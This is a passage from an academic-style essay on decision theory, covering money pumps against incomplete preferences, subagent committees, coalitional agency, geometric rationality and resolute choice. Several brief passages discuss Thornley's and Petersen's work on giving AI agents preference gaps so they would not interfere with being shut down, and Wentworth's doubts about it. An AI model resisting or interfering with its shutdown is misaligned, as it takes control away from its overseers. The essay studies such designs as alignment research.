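There is nevertheless a simple money pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with an extra dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but leaves B unranked against both. No utility function fits this pattern, as John Wentworth and David Lorell show with pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*.

The agent starts with A+. Someone offers B for A+, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The same person then offers A for B, and the agent accepts again. It now has the egg without the dollar, and this could happen even if it knew about both offers in advance. The clarinettist who ended up in the poorer of two legal careers made the same two moves.

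This pump is less reliable than the one used on the academic with cyclic preferences, because she preferred to accept every swap, whereas the agent with the egg could refuse either trade without going against any preference. If it accepts the first and refuses the second, whoever is running the pump has only traded an album for an egg and a dollar.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the album, it turned down A+. The egg alone is worse than A+, so the rule forbids the second trade and the agent keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against the agent's preferences, since it does not prefer the egg to the album.

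Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose an agent turns down X and then faces a choice between Y and Z, where the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. That leaves only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are therefore worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

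The rule can harm an agent who lacks foresight. A reader of *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines someone who turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and so never marries. If she can't rank single life against these marriages, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy. But if she would rather marry one of the later suitors than stay single, the rule makes her act against her preferences.

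The rule also requires memory. When someone offers the egg for the album, nothing about either object shows that the agent once had an egg and a dollar. But the agent needn't remember every offer. If it has turned down both A+ and A, it can forget A, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the basic pump against cyclic preferences assumes an agent without memory. Gustafsson's pumps for agents that plan ahead answer that objection, but to defend completeness he also has to show that a rational agent would ignore the options it has turned down.

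### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump doesn't force anyone to lose. But he rejects rules like Thornley's, because they make the agent care about a sunk cost. By the time the agent holds the album, he argues, it can no longer have the egg with the dollar. It should choose between the album and the egg by its preference between them, and it has none, so taking the egg is not irrational. Hammond's theorem relies on the same premise, that only the options still available should matter.

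The two trades together are irrational, however, because they lose a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson holds that when a sequence of choices is irrational, the fault must lie in one of the choices or in the agent's preferences or beliefs. If the preferences and beliefs are rational, the first trade must be at fault, because the second is not. Whether the first trade is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the agent should refuse the album even if it would have kept it. More generally, the agent should not take a step that might leave it with something worse than it can have now and that can't lead to anything better.

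An agent that takes this precaution escapes Chang's pump but not a longer one. Suppose the agent has the egg and two dollars, and knows that it will get up to four offers, one at a time. The offers stop once it accepts one.

| Choice | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | Egg and $1 |
| Accept the second offer | Egg |
| Accept the third offer | Album and $1 |
| Accept the fourth offer | Album |
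| Refuse all four | Egg and $2 |

The agent ranks each object above the same object with less money, but leaves every egg option unranked against every album option, so at the fourth offer it might take the album or keep the egg and two dollars. The third offer is the album and a dollar. Refusing it might leave the agent with the album alone, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better, so the agent would accept. At the second offer, it is therefore in effect choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and might take either. The first offer is the egg and a dollar. Refusing it might leave the agent with the egg alone, and can't lead to anything better than the offer. So the agent accepts the first offer and loses a dollar, though it could have kept the egg and both dollars by refusing all four.

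Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. Critics have objected most to the ones that support the agent's precaution at the third offer, where it takes the album and a dollar for fear of later taking the album alone. The agent will make that later choice itself, and could just keep the egg and two dollars. The precaution would make sense if the album with a dollar and the egg with two were exactly equal, because the slightest chance of something worse would then decide the choice. But if there is a gap between them rather than a tie, such a small chance need not decide it. Someone with no preference between apples and bananas needn't prefer a banana to an apple that carries a tiny risk of turning out to be a slightly worse banana.

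Thornley's rule stops the longer pump too. At the fourth offer, the agent has already turned down the album with a dollar, so the rule forbids taking the album alone. At the second offer, it has already turned down the egg with a dollar, so the rule forbids taking the egg alone. If the agent refuses the first offer, it will end up with either the egg and two dollars or the album and one dollar. Neither is worse than the egg and one dollar, and the egg and two dollars is better, so the agent has no reason to accept the first offer.

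Gustafsson discusses a similar rule from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that one should follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson concedes that the longer pump would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. Suppose the agent planned to refuse everything and has reached the fourth offer. It never preferred that plan to ending up with the album alone. Its only reason against the album alone was that it could have had a dollar as well, and that is no longer possible.

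In his view, an agent's certainty that it will follow a rule makes no difference, because none of his assumptions is about what the agent expects itself to do. That position is reasonable if the question is which preferences are rational, but the argument about AI is a prediction about how agents will behave. An agent that reliably follows Thornley's rule keeps its dollar whether or not breaking the rule would be a mistake. The longer money pump therefore gives little reason to expect capable agents to lose their preferential gaps.

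### Cocoa, coffee and the status quo

Economists defended leaving some options unranked long before this debate. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought a rational person might decline to compare options they would never face, or that were too complicated to judge. He also imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the two chances are reversed. The standard theory implies that this person is indifferent at some exact probability, but Aumann saw no reason why they should have to name one.

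If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, these preferences fit any utility for cocoa between 0.25 and 0.75. One can also read such a gap as a disagreement among subagents, parts of the drinker that have their own preferences and value cocoa differently. Aumann proved that an agent with gaps still has utility functions of a weaker kind, which always give a preferred option a higher number but may also give different numbers to two options the agent hasn't ranked.

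Gustafsson answers the worry about difficult comparisons by pointing out that a calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum, only a procedure for finding it. Similarly, complete preferences require only that the agent would rank two options if it compared them. But a procedure could also return the answer that two options are unranked, and the analogy gives no reason why it shouldn't. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out exactly when examples like the egg with the extra dollar reveal incomplete preferences, and found that such examples need not pose a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

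The economist Michael Mandler has defended another rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, under which an agent keeps what it has unless offered something it prefers. Such an agent never gives up the egg and dollar for the album, so Chang's pump cannot start. The agent also needs no memory to follow the rule. Each trade is an improvement, so if its strict preferences are transitive, it never holds anything worse than an offer it has refused.

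However, the agent may miss a gain. Suppose it holds only the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If it looks only at the first swap, it keeps the egg because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and so misses the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell assumed that agents with gaps behave much like this, and concluded that such agents follow dominated strategies.

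### Choosing among whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replied that the loss comes from how the agent chooses, and that the agent can avoid it without filling any gaps in its preferences. The essay supports Thornley's proposal to give AI agents such gaps so that they would let people shut them down. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

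Petersen's rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent first discards any option it likes less than another, then discards anything it regards as exactly equal to a discarded option. If the agent prefers Z to Y and is indifferent between Y and X, it discards X as well as Y, even if it can't rank X against Z directly.

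Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. This means that if an agent finds each option in a series at least as preferable as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last to the first. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes money pumps for the same condition that don't assume completeness, so this part of the standard argument also applies to agents that leave some options unranked.

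Petersen applies Bradley's test to plans that cover the whole decision tree. At each choice point, the agent follows a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat earlier. The earlier comparison only decides between plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never acts against its preferences.

At the start of Chang's pump, the agent rules out the plan that ends with the egg alone, because keeping the egg and dollar is better. Because of the tie-breaker, the agent still rules it out once it holds the album. In the reversed case, the agent starts with the egg alone, and keeping it is worse than making both swaps. The agent therefore swaps the egg for the album, then either keeps the album or swaps it for the egg and dollar.

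Comparing plans in advance can also prevent losses that Thornley's rule misses. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the agent will get. After heads, it can have the egg and a dollar or the album. After tails, it can have the egg or the album and a dollar. The agent has turned nothing down before the toss, so Thornley's rule permits any of these options. But if it would take the album after heads and the egg after tails, it has an even chance of either object without a dollar, when the opposite choices would have given it the same chance of either object with a dollar. An agent that compares plans before the toss can reject the worse plan, though it must then stick to its decision after the toss, when it faces only one of the two choices.

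Petersen proves that an agent that knows the tree and follows the rule ends up only with outcomes that passed Bradley's test at the start. The result extends to trees with chance events if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent reasons backwards from the end of the tree, the result holds without this restriction.

### Whether the gaps fill up

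An agent that avoids anything worse than what it has turned down might eventually behave as though it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling. In a part of the essay written with Eric Chen, he argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what lies ahead. Several plans may be acceptable at the start, and the agent picks one arbitrarily. After that we can predict its moves, even though it doesn't prefer that plan to the others. Similarly, once a hungry and thirsty mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, although it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

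Wentworth was not persuaded, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had a complete ranking that fits the plan, so the first step has in effect filled the gaps. If the gaps are meant to stop an AI from interfering with its off switch, its actual behavior is what matters, and the other plans it might have picked don't help.

Petersen replied that a ranking that fits one decision may fail to predict the next. Suppose an agent can choose from A+, A and B, and might take either A+ or B. A complete ranking allows both only if A+ and B are exactly equal. If the agent then chooses from A+, B and B+, where B+ is the album with a dollar, that ranking puts B+ above A+, so the agent should never take A+. An agent with a gap between A+ and B still might take A+. So the gap can affect behaviour over repeated decisions, but this does not fully answer Wentworth, who was concerned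 with what the agent does after it has settled on a plan.

Gaps can shrink when an offer comes as a surprise. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg with a dollar, thinking the choice is final. Then someone unexpectedly offers it the egg alone in exchange. To avoid ending up with less than it could have had, the agent must refuse, and it will look as though it prefers the album to the egg.

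Petersen proves limits to this effect. If surprises add further choices but no new outcomes, none of the gaps in the agent's preferences get filled. For surprises that do add outcomes, Petersen assumes that the options fall into classes, and that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent's choice among the best options of the different classes then stays arbitrary, however many choices it makes.

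Many ordinary gaps in preference don't meet that assumption. Most people would prefer an egg with a million dollars to both the album and the egg alone. The assumption would then put all three in one class, even though the album and the egg alone are unranked. The proofs for surprises also leave out chance events, so it remains open how far gaps would survive in a realistic environment.

### What the ranking leaves to the rule

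In these examples, the agent's partial ranking determines what counts as a loss, and its rule prevents the loss. If the agent did not prefer A+ to A, ending up with A would not be a loss. The clarinettist had the same kind of ranking but no rule to prevent a loss.

A utility maximiser doesn't need a separate rule about the past, because no single ranking that places A+ above A would lead it to trade A+ for B and then B for A. After making the first trade, it would refuse the second even if it had forgotten ever having A+.

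For an agent with gaps that follows Thornley's rule, the right choice may depend on its history. Two such agents may have the same preferences and both hold the album, but if only one of them has turned down the egg and dollar, that agent must refuse an offer of the egg, while the other may accept. This violates Hammond's premise that only what lies ahead should matter, and Gustafsson would say that the agent that refuses is giving weight to a sunk cost. But neither agent ends up with anything worse than it could have had, so the threat of loss alone gives neither a reason to fill its gap.

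## Committees and coalitions as single agents

A committee, a company or a married couple can act as a single agent. Its choices depend on both what each member wants and how the members decide together. Some researchers think that individual minds work in much the same way, and that a good decision procedure can make an agent's choices coherent even when no utility function describes them.

### The pizza committee

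John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza. It will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap one topping for the other, so it keeps whichever it has, as it would under Mandler's rule.

We can draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the agent would swap it for. If the arrows never form a loop, we can order the pizzas so that every arrow points forward, then number them by position. Plain might get 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and both toppings 3. Wentworth calls this numbering a weak utility function, and it resembles the kind Aumann described for agents with gaps in their preferences. But we could just as well give mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2, and either choice suggests a preference between the toppings that the agent doesn't have.

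Wentworth instead thinks of the agent as a committee of two that trades only when both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other has the opposite preferences.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any trade that lowers its own utility. Adding a topping lowers nobody's utility, so the committee agrees to it. Swapping pepperoni for mushrooms lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes the swap, and the second member vetoes the reverse.

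This committee cannot be exploited by a money pump. Suppose both members also want money, though each values its topping at more than a few cents. A money pump would be a series of trades that returns the committee to its original pizza with less money, which is worse for both members. At least one of those trades would have to lower a member's utility, and that member would veto it.

No utility function over pizzas and money fits the committee's behaviour, because the committee has a gap in its preferences like the clarinettist's. It won't swap either topping for the other, and the pepperoni member vetoes the mushroom pizza even when it comes with a penny.

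Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. The four pizzas need two members. If we add olives as a third topping, there are eight pizzas and the committee needs three members. An agent that ranks every option needs only one member, so an ordinary utility maximiser is a special case. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

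Like an agent that follows Mandler's rule, the committee avoids sure losses but can miss gains. Wentworth later gave this problem more weight in *Why Not Subagents?*

The original argument also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth called handling it a wide-open problem. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved a related result for lotteries. They kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, but dropped completeness. The agent then has a set of utility functions, and it finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. But their theorem assumes fixed preferences, and Wentworth also wanted to cover agents whose preferences depend on their history.

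### Markets and hidden state

Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this by counting New York as two states, one for each route. The traveller's preferences between states defined this way no longer depend on the route, so a committee can represent them as before. The traveller can't exchange one version of New York for the other, and has no preference between them.

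Wentworth's main example of an agent with a hidden state is a financial market. People usually think of markets as very hard to exploit, yet a market in general has no utility function, because what it holds depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders.

For example, suppose Ines and Omar have $500 each. Ines keeps three quarters of her money in shipping shares and the rest in mining shares, and Omar does the reverse. They bet $300 on an election. If Ines wins, she has $800 and Omar has $200, so together they will hold $650 of shipping and $350 of mining. If Omar wins, they will hold $350 of shipping and $650 of mining. The bet changes neither the share prices nor their total wealth, so a single investor would want the same portfolio either way, unless two portfolios tied for best. The winner also won't agree to undo the bet, since that would mean giving up $300. The market therefore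 has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, just as the committee has none between pepperoni and mushrooms.

Economists say such a market has no representative agent. They have shown this for particular kinds of market, but readers who searched the literature for a proof as general as Wentworth's claim did not find one.

Unanimity doesn't completely determine what a market will do. If an outsider offers $5,000 for five shares, various traders can supply the shares and divide the money in many ways without leaving anyone worse off. Economists call the range of efficient divisions the contract curve. Settling on one point on the curve requires something more, such as a rule that everyone trades at the same price.

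### Why the voting rule matters

One reader of Wentworth's essay observed that its argument depends entirely on the unanimity requirement rather than on the subagents. Wentworth largely agreed, adding that other structures, such as markets, can behave like unanimous committees without looking like them.

We can see the reader's point by changing the voting rule but keeping the same members. In *Public Reason, Social Choice, and Cooperation* (2001), the legal scholar Chapman describes three people buying a car together. They rank the cars as follows.

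| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Black sports car | White sports car | White family car |
| Person B | White family car | Black sports car | White sports car |
| Person C | White sports car | White family car | Black sports car |

Suppose A, B and C own the white sports car, decide by majority, and can swap cars for a small fee. A and B vote to swap it for the black sports car. B and C then vote to swap that for the white family car, and A and C vote to swap that for the white sports car. They have now paid three fees and own the car they started with. Each person's ranking is consistent, so the loss comes from deciding by majority. If they had required unanimity, they would have rejected every swap.

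Majority voting can also produce contradictory beliefs. Chapman imagines three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the conduct breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
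| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but there is a majority for finding a contract, a majority for finding a breach, and a majority against liability. If the judges vote only on the outcome, the defendant wins, but A and B can't write a joint opinion explaining why, because they disagree on both issues. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on contract and breach and deducing liability from the results. Its findings are then consistent, but it holds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges would have ruled against liability.

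This is consistency of judgement, not of preference. The three findings must fit together because liability follows logically from the other two. Chapman contrasts the case with a group whose members vote in the same pattern on a white sports car. Most like the colour and most like the type of car, but most don't want it. This isn't a contradiction, because liking a car's colour and type doesn't commit anyone to wanting the car. So voting on the premises can keep a court's findings consistent, but it doesn't give the court a ranking of outcomes or protect a group from money pumps.

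Procedures can also make cycles of preference less likely. The economist Amartya Sen proved that majorities can't cycle among three options if every voter ranks a particular one either best or worst. The car buyers don't meet this condition, since each car is somebody's second choice. Chapman applies the idea to criminal trials, where the outcomes are acquittal, a lenient sentence and a severe one. A judge might prefer a lenient sentence to acquittal, and acquittal to a severe sentence, which puts acquittal in the middle. If the court has to decide on guilt before it considers the sentence, that judge must rank acquittal either above or below both sentences.

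But a judge who fears a severe sentence may vote to acquit someone they think is guilty. Voting on the premises has the same weakness. If Judge A mainly wants the defendant to win, A can falsely deny that there was a contract. Since B also denies it, the court finds no contract and the defendant wins. These procedures work as intended only if the members answer honestly.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

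The AI researcher Richard Ngo has tried to build a general theory of agency around problems like these. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with one another. One of his examples is a medieval believer who wants above all to get to heaven, then learns that souls and heaven don't exist. If the goal were completely fixed, the believer would have to keep acting on ever stranger hypotheses in which heaven did exist. It makes more sense to drop the goal or turn it into something similar, such as avoiding torture in this life. Ngo wants to explain how goals can change like this while keeping some protection.

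In 2025 he described what he thinks expected utility theory is missing. The theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but agents use the same concepts for both, so learning new concepts changes both. Agents also often act on habits learned by trial and error before they know what those habits are good for. And under the standard theory, which follows a theorem of John Harsanyi's, several utility maximisers that merge will maximise a weighted average of their utilities, which gives the members no separate way to defend their interests afterwards.

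Ngo proposes thinking of agents as coalitions of subagents, which cooperate and compete and may themselves be coalitions of smaller subagents. He wants one theory to cover the desires within a person, the people in a company and the states in a federation. A coalition makes its choices by a procedure its members have agreed on. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, when one person cuts a cake and another chooses the first slice, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly.

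Ngo suggests different procedures for different tasks. Subagents could make predictions through a betting market, which would reward the accurate ones. A plan usually needs control over many actions at once, so subagents could bid for the right to carry out theirs. Events can show that a prediction was wrong but not that a value was, so he would have subagents vote on disagreements about values.

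He hypothesises that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination. He has not proved this, and he calls the work vague and tentative. *Coalitional agency* also leaves open which axiom should replace independence, and why a later subagent would keep a promise made by an earlier, less informed one.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, formalized part of the idea that a coalition can be treated as a single agent. They represent each member as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes the member favours. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The coalition's distribution is a geometric average of its members' distributions. With two equally weighted members,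 we multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second member | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Coalition | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

The coalition gives the compromise a higher probability than either member did alone, which raises each member's expected utility from about −0.36 under its own distribution to −0.32 under the coalition's. Ordinary averaging would give probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and each member's expected utility would fall to −0.45.

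Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. The same is true of geometric averaging when two members disagree about only two possible outcomes, since neither outcome is a compromise. For some sets of members, no choice of weights benefits everyone. A member can also gain when some of its own subagents do not. For example, a person may benefit from joining a hard-working team, although the part of them that wants to sleep does not. These results show when a coalition could suit everyone, but the model takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain how the members would bargain over them or what would keep them honest.

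Coalitional agency can't describe every agent. A chess program that searches for moves using a fixed scoring function has no obvious subagents. A coalition that works well may be hard to tell from a single agent. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but it looks and acts like one jellyfish. Ngo accepts that the difference would disappear in an agent that could plan for every consideration. He thinks it matters for agents with more limited foresight, even very intelligent ones. One subagent may come up with a clever plan, and Ngo wants the decision to be influenced by another that can't find the flaw but knows from experience that such plans tend to fail.

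### A couple choosing a city

Ngo's doubts about independence come partly from Scott Garrabrant, who treats a married couple as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will move there if he gets the job, and they agree in advance to live in Atlanta if he doesn't. They think this is fair because Bob already has an 80% chance of getting what he wants.

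Garrabrant gives no utilities for the cities, but these fit the story.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Garrabrant's method is to choose the option with the highest geometric average of the members' expected utilities. With two equally weighted members, this is the option with the highest product. Of the first two cities, Boston has the higher product, 6 compared with 3. When California is possible, we first work out each person's expected utility for each plan, then multiply the two people's values.

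California if possible, otherwise Atlanta:

(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.2 × 8.2 = 18.04

California if possible, otherwise Boston:

(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2) × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3) = 2.0 × 8.6 = 17.20

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options reverses their preference, which violates independence. The reversal happens because they multiply their utilities, and a product responds to proportional changes. Without California, switching from Atlanta to Boston triples Bob's utility. With the 80% chance of California, the same switch raises Bob's expected utility by only about 5% and lowers Alice's by about 9%. If the couple added their utilities instead, California would contribute the same amount to both options, and they would choose Boston either way.

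The essay *unpacking geometric rationality* explains the product as a form of bargaining that John Nash proposed. Each person measures an option by how much better it is than what they could get without an agreement. They then choose the option with the highest product of gains. They don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 100 multiplies every product by 100. But the choice does depend on their fallbacks, which set the zero points. If Bob's fallback were worse, so that each of Bob's numbers were 5 higher, Atlanta would score 3 × 6 = 18 and Boston 2 × 8 = 16, and they would choose Atlanta even with no chance of California. With more than two members, the zero points are harder to set, since some members could leave and form a smaller group.

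A group that maximises the product of its members' expected utilities can also prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. Suppose one option is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and another is worth 1 to Alice and 4 to Bob, so each has a product of 4. A fair coin toss between them gives both people an expected utility of 2.5, so its product is 6.25. An expected utility maximiser would never strictly prefer a lottery to all of its outcomes.

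One objection is that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. If moving to Atlanta after losing the California job counts as a different outcome from moving there when that job was never possible, a single utility function can fit the couple's choices. Adding regret to the outcomes of the Allais gambles works the same way. Distinguishing the outcomes is reasonable if the couple care about fairness, but it makes the value of living in Atlanta depend on something that could have happened but didn't.

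Another objection is that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant assumes that they have no efficient way to do this, which is partly why the example concerns a decision as large as where to spend their lives. Critics also doubt that a couple has preferences, rather than a procedure for settling disagreements. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not, and thinks it can make sense for one person to balance competing desires in the same way.

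The most serious worry is that the couple will lose money. Suppose they plan on Atlanta, the job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they start over with only the two remaining cities, Boston wins by 6 to 3, so they pay, even though they could have kept the penny by planning on Boston from the start.

Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down. They chose Atlanta because of how well Bob would have done in California, and they still give that possibility weight after it has gone. He adds that they could reason this way even if they had never discussed what to do without the job, by asking what they would have agreed to beforehand. But they are protected only if they do reason this way. *Unpacking geometric rationality* points out that an agent of this kind has to keep track of the policy it is carrying out, because it will pay the penny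 if it treats each decision as a new one.

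## Agents that keep to a plan

Garrabrant's couple refuse to pay the penny because they treat Atlanta as part of an agreement they have already made. One person can do much the same with a plan. If someone resolves on Monday to go running on Tuesday and then goes, her choices are coherent even if she woke up wanting to stay in bed.

An agent that keeps to a plan can violate independence because it rejects one premise of Hammond's theorem, that a choice depends only on what can still happen. It still satisfies his premise that only consequences matter. It picks a plan for the whole tree, as if from a list, and then follows it, so rearranging the tree doesn't change the outcome.

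### One treat and two children

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the example of a parent with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that the parent prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss.

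If only what can still happen matters, Benjamin has a good argument. Whichever child loses the next toss can make the same argument, so the parent will never hand over the treat. If each toss cost a penny, the parent would keep paying. An expected utility maximiser can't get into this position, because it always values at least one of a lottery's outcomes as highly as the lottery itself.

Machina's parent tells Benjamin that he has had his chance. To see why this is consistent, suppose the parent scores a plan by multiplying the two children's chances of getting the treat. A single toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving the treat to either child outright scores 1 × 0 = 0. Benjamin wants a second toss only because he lost the first. A plan that allowed a second toss only when Benjamin lost would give Abigail a 25% chance and Benjamin a 75% chance, so it would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875,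 less than a single toss. Tossing again whoever won would score 0.25, the same as a single toss. As long as the parent keeps judging the whole procedure, the parent has no reason to toss again.

Machina thought people could treat risk in general this way. In a passage that Johanna Thoma quotes in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), he writes that a risk someone ran that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, this keeps an agent consistent because the agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones, taking into account the risk it has already borne. Its later choices therefore always match its plan. The parent doesn't have to resist tossing again, because they don't want to.

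The example is persuasive partly because the parent cares about fairness. A defender of expected utility can include that concern in the outcomes, as with Schwarz's mother. It is less obvious why a past risk should matter to someone who only wants money.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of preferences that violate independence. Someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way.

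Suppose three people with these preferences each play the following game. The player rolls a die and gets nothing on a 1 or 2. On any other number, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a coin toss that pays $3 million on heads and nothing on tails. Before the roll, she can pay $100 to bind herself to the coin toss. At that point, planning to take the coin toss gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and planning to take the sure money gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Given her preferences, she favors the coin toss before the roll but the sure million if she gets to choose after it.

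A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best at the time, without asking whether she will carry it out. She plans to take the coin toss and sees no need to pay for a commitment. When the die shows 3 or more, she changes her mind and takes the million.

A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would change her mind. She therefore pays the $100 to bind herself, just as the chooser with Allais preferences and foresight paid a dollar to lock in the gamble.

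A resolute chooser carries out the plan she chose, even where she would choose differently if she considered only what lies ahead. She keeps her $100, and when the die shows 3 or more she takes the coin toss.

The table shows what each of them gains or loses. Each column has a probability of one third.

| Chooser | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 to 6, coin lands heads | Die shows 3 to 6, coin lands tails |
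|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Sophisticated | −$100 | $3 million − $100 | −$100 |
| Resolute | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |

The sophisticated chooser does $100 worse than the resolute one in every column. The naive chooser has no such sure loss, since she does best of the three when the coin lands tails. The objection to her is that she ends up with a gamble she ranked below another she could have had. Resoluteness also has a risk, shown in the last column, where the resolute chooser gets nothing after turning down a million dollars that she would have taken if she had looked only ahead.

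The essay *On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers, like resolute ones, are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that sophisticated choosers, as usually defined, are not immune, because they can pay for something they could have kept for free. The author accepted this and added a note saying that resolute choice is the safer of the two. All three methods would lead an expected utility maximiser to the same choices, because its preference wouldn't change with the roll.

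### McClennen's bargain between selves

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He treats the person before the roll and the person after it as two selves who want different things. The sophisticated chooser treats her later self as an opponent whose moves she must predict and block. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) compares this to how game theory analyses players who can't cooperate. McClennen thought a single agent could instead reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

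In the dice game, the resolute chooser's earlier and later selves cooperate, and by the standards of both she does better than the sophisticated chooser. The earlier self gets the gamble she wanted and keeps her $100. The later self would prefer the sure million, but if she were disposed to take it, the earlier self would have paid to bind her, leaving her with the same coin toss and $100 less.

But the later self gets her part of the bargain first. By the time she has to act, her earlier self has already declined to pay, and nothing stops her from taking the million. People who bargain with each other have the same problem, but they can refuse to deal with a cheat again, which a past self can't do. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* therefore treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with McClennen's theory.

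Resolute choice also makes planning harder. A forward-looking agent can solve a decision tree from the end, settling each later choice without considering the rest of the tree. If the right choice depends on branches that chance has already ruled out, this method can do only part of the work at best. With ten choice points and two options at each, working backwards takes ten comparisons, while a resolute agent may have to compare as many as 1,024 complete plans.

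### Bratman on intention

People rarely compare complete plans. They decide, for example, to take the nine o'clock train and work out the rest later. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around such partial plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

Bratman argues that intentions differ from desires. A person who knows that a concert and a dinner clash can rationally want to go to both, but she can't rationally intend to go to both. A desire is one of the things she weighs when deciding, whereas an intention settles the question and will lead her to act unless something changes. Intentions also differ from beliefs about what one will do. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will, because he knows he often pedals past it without thinking.

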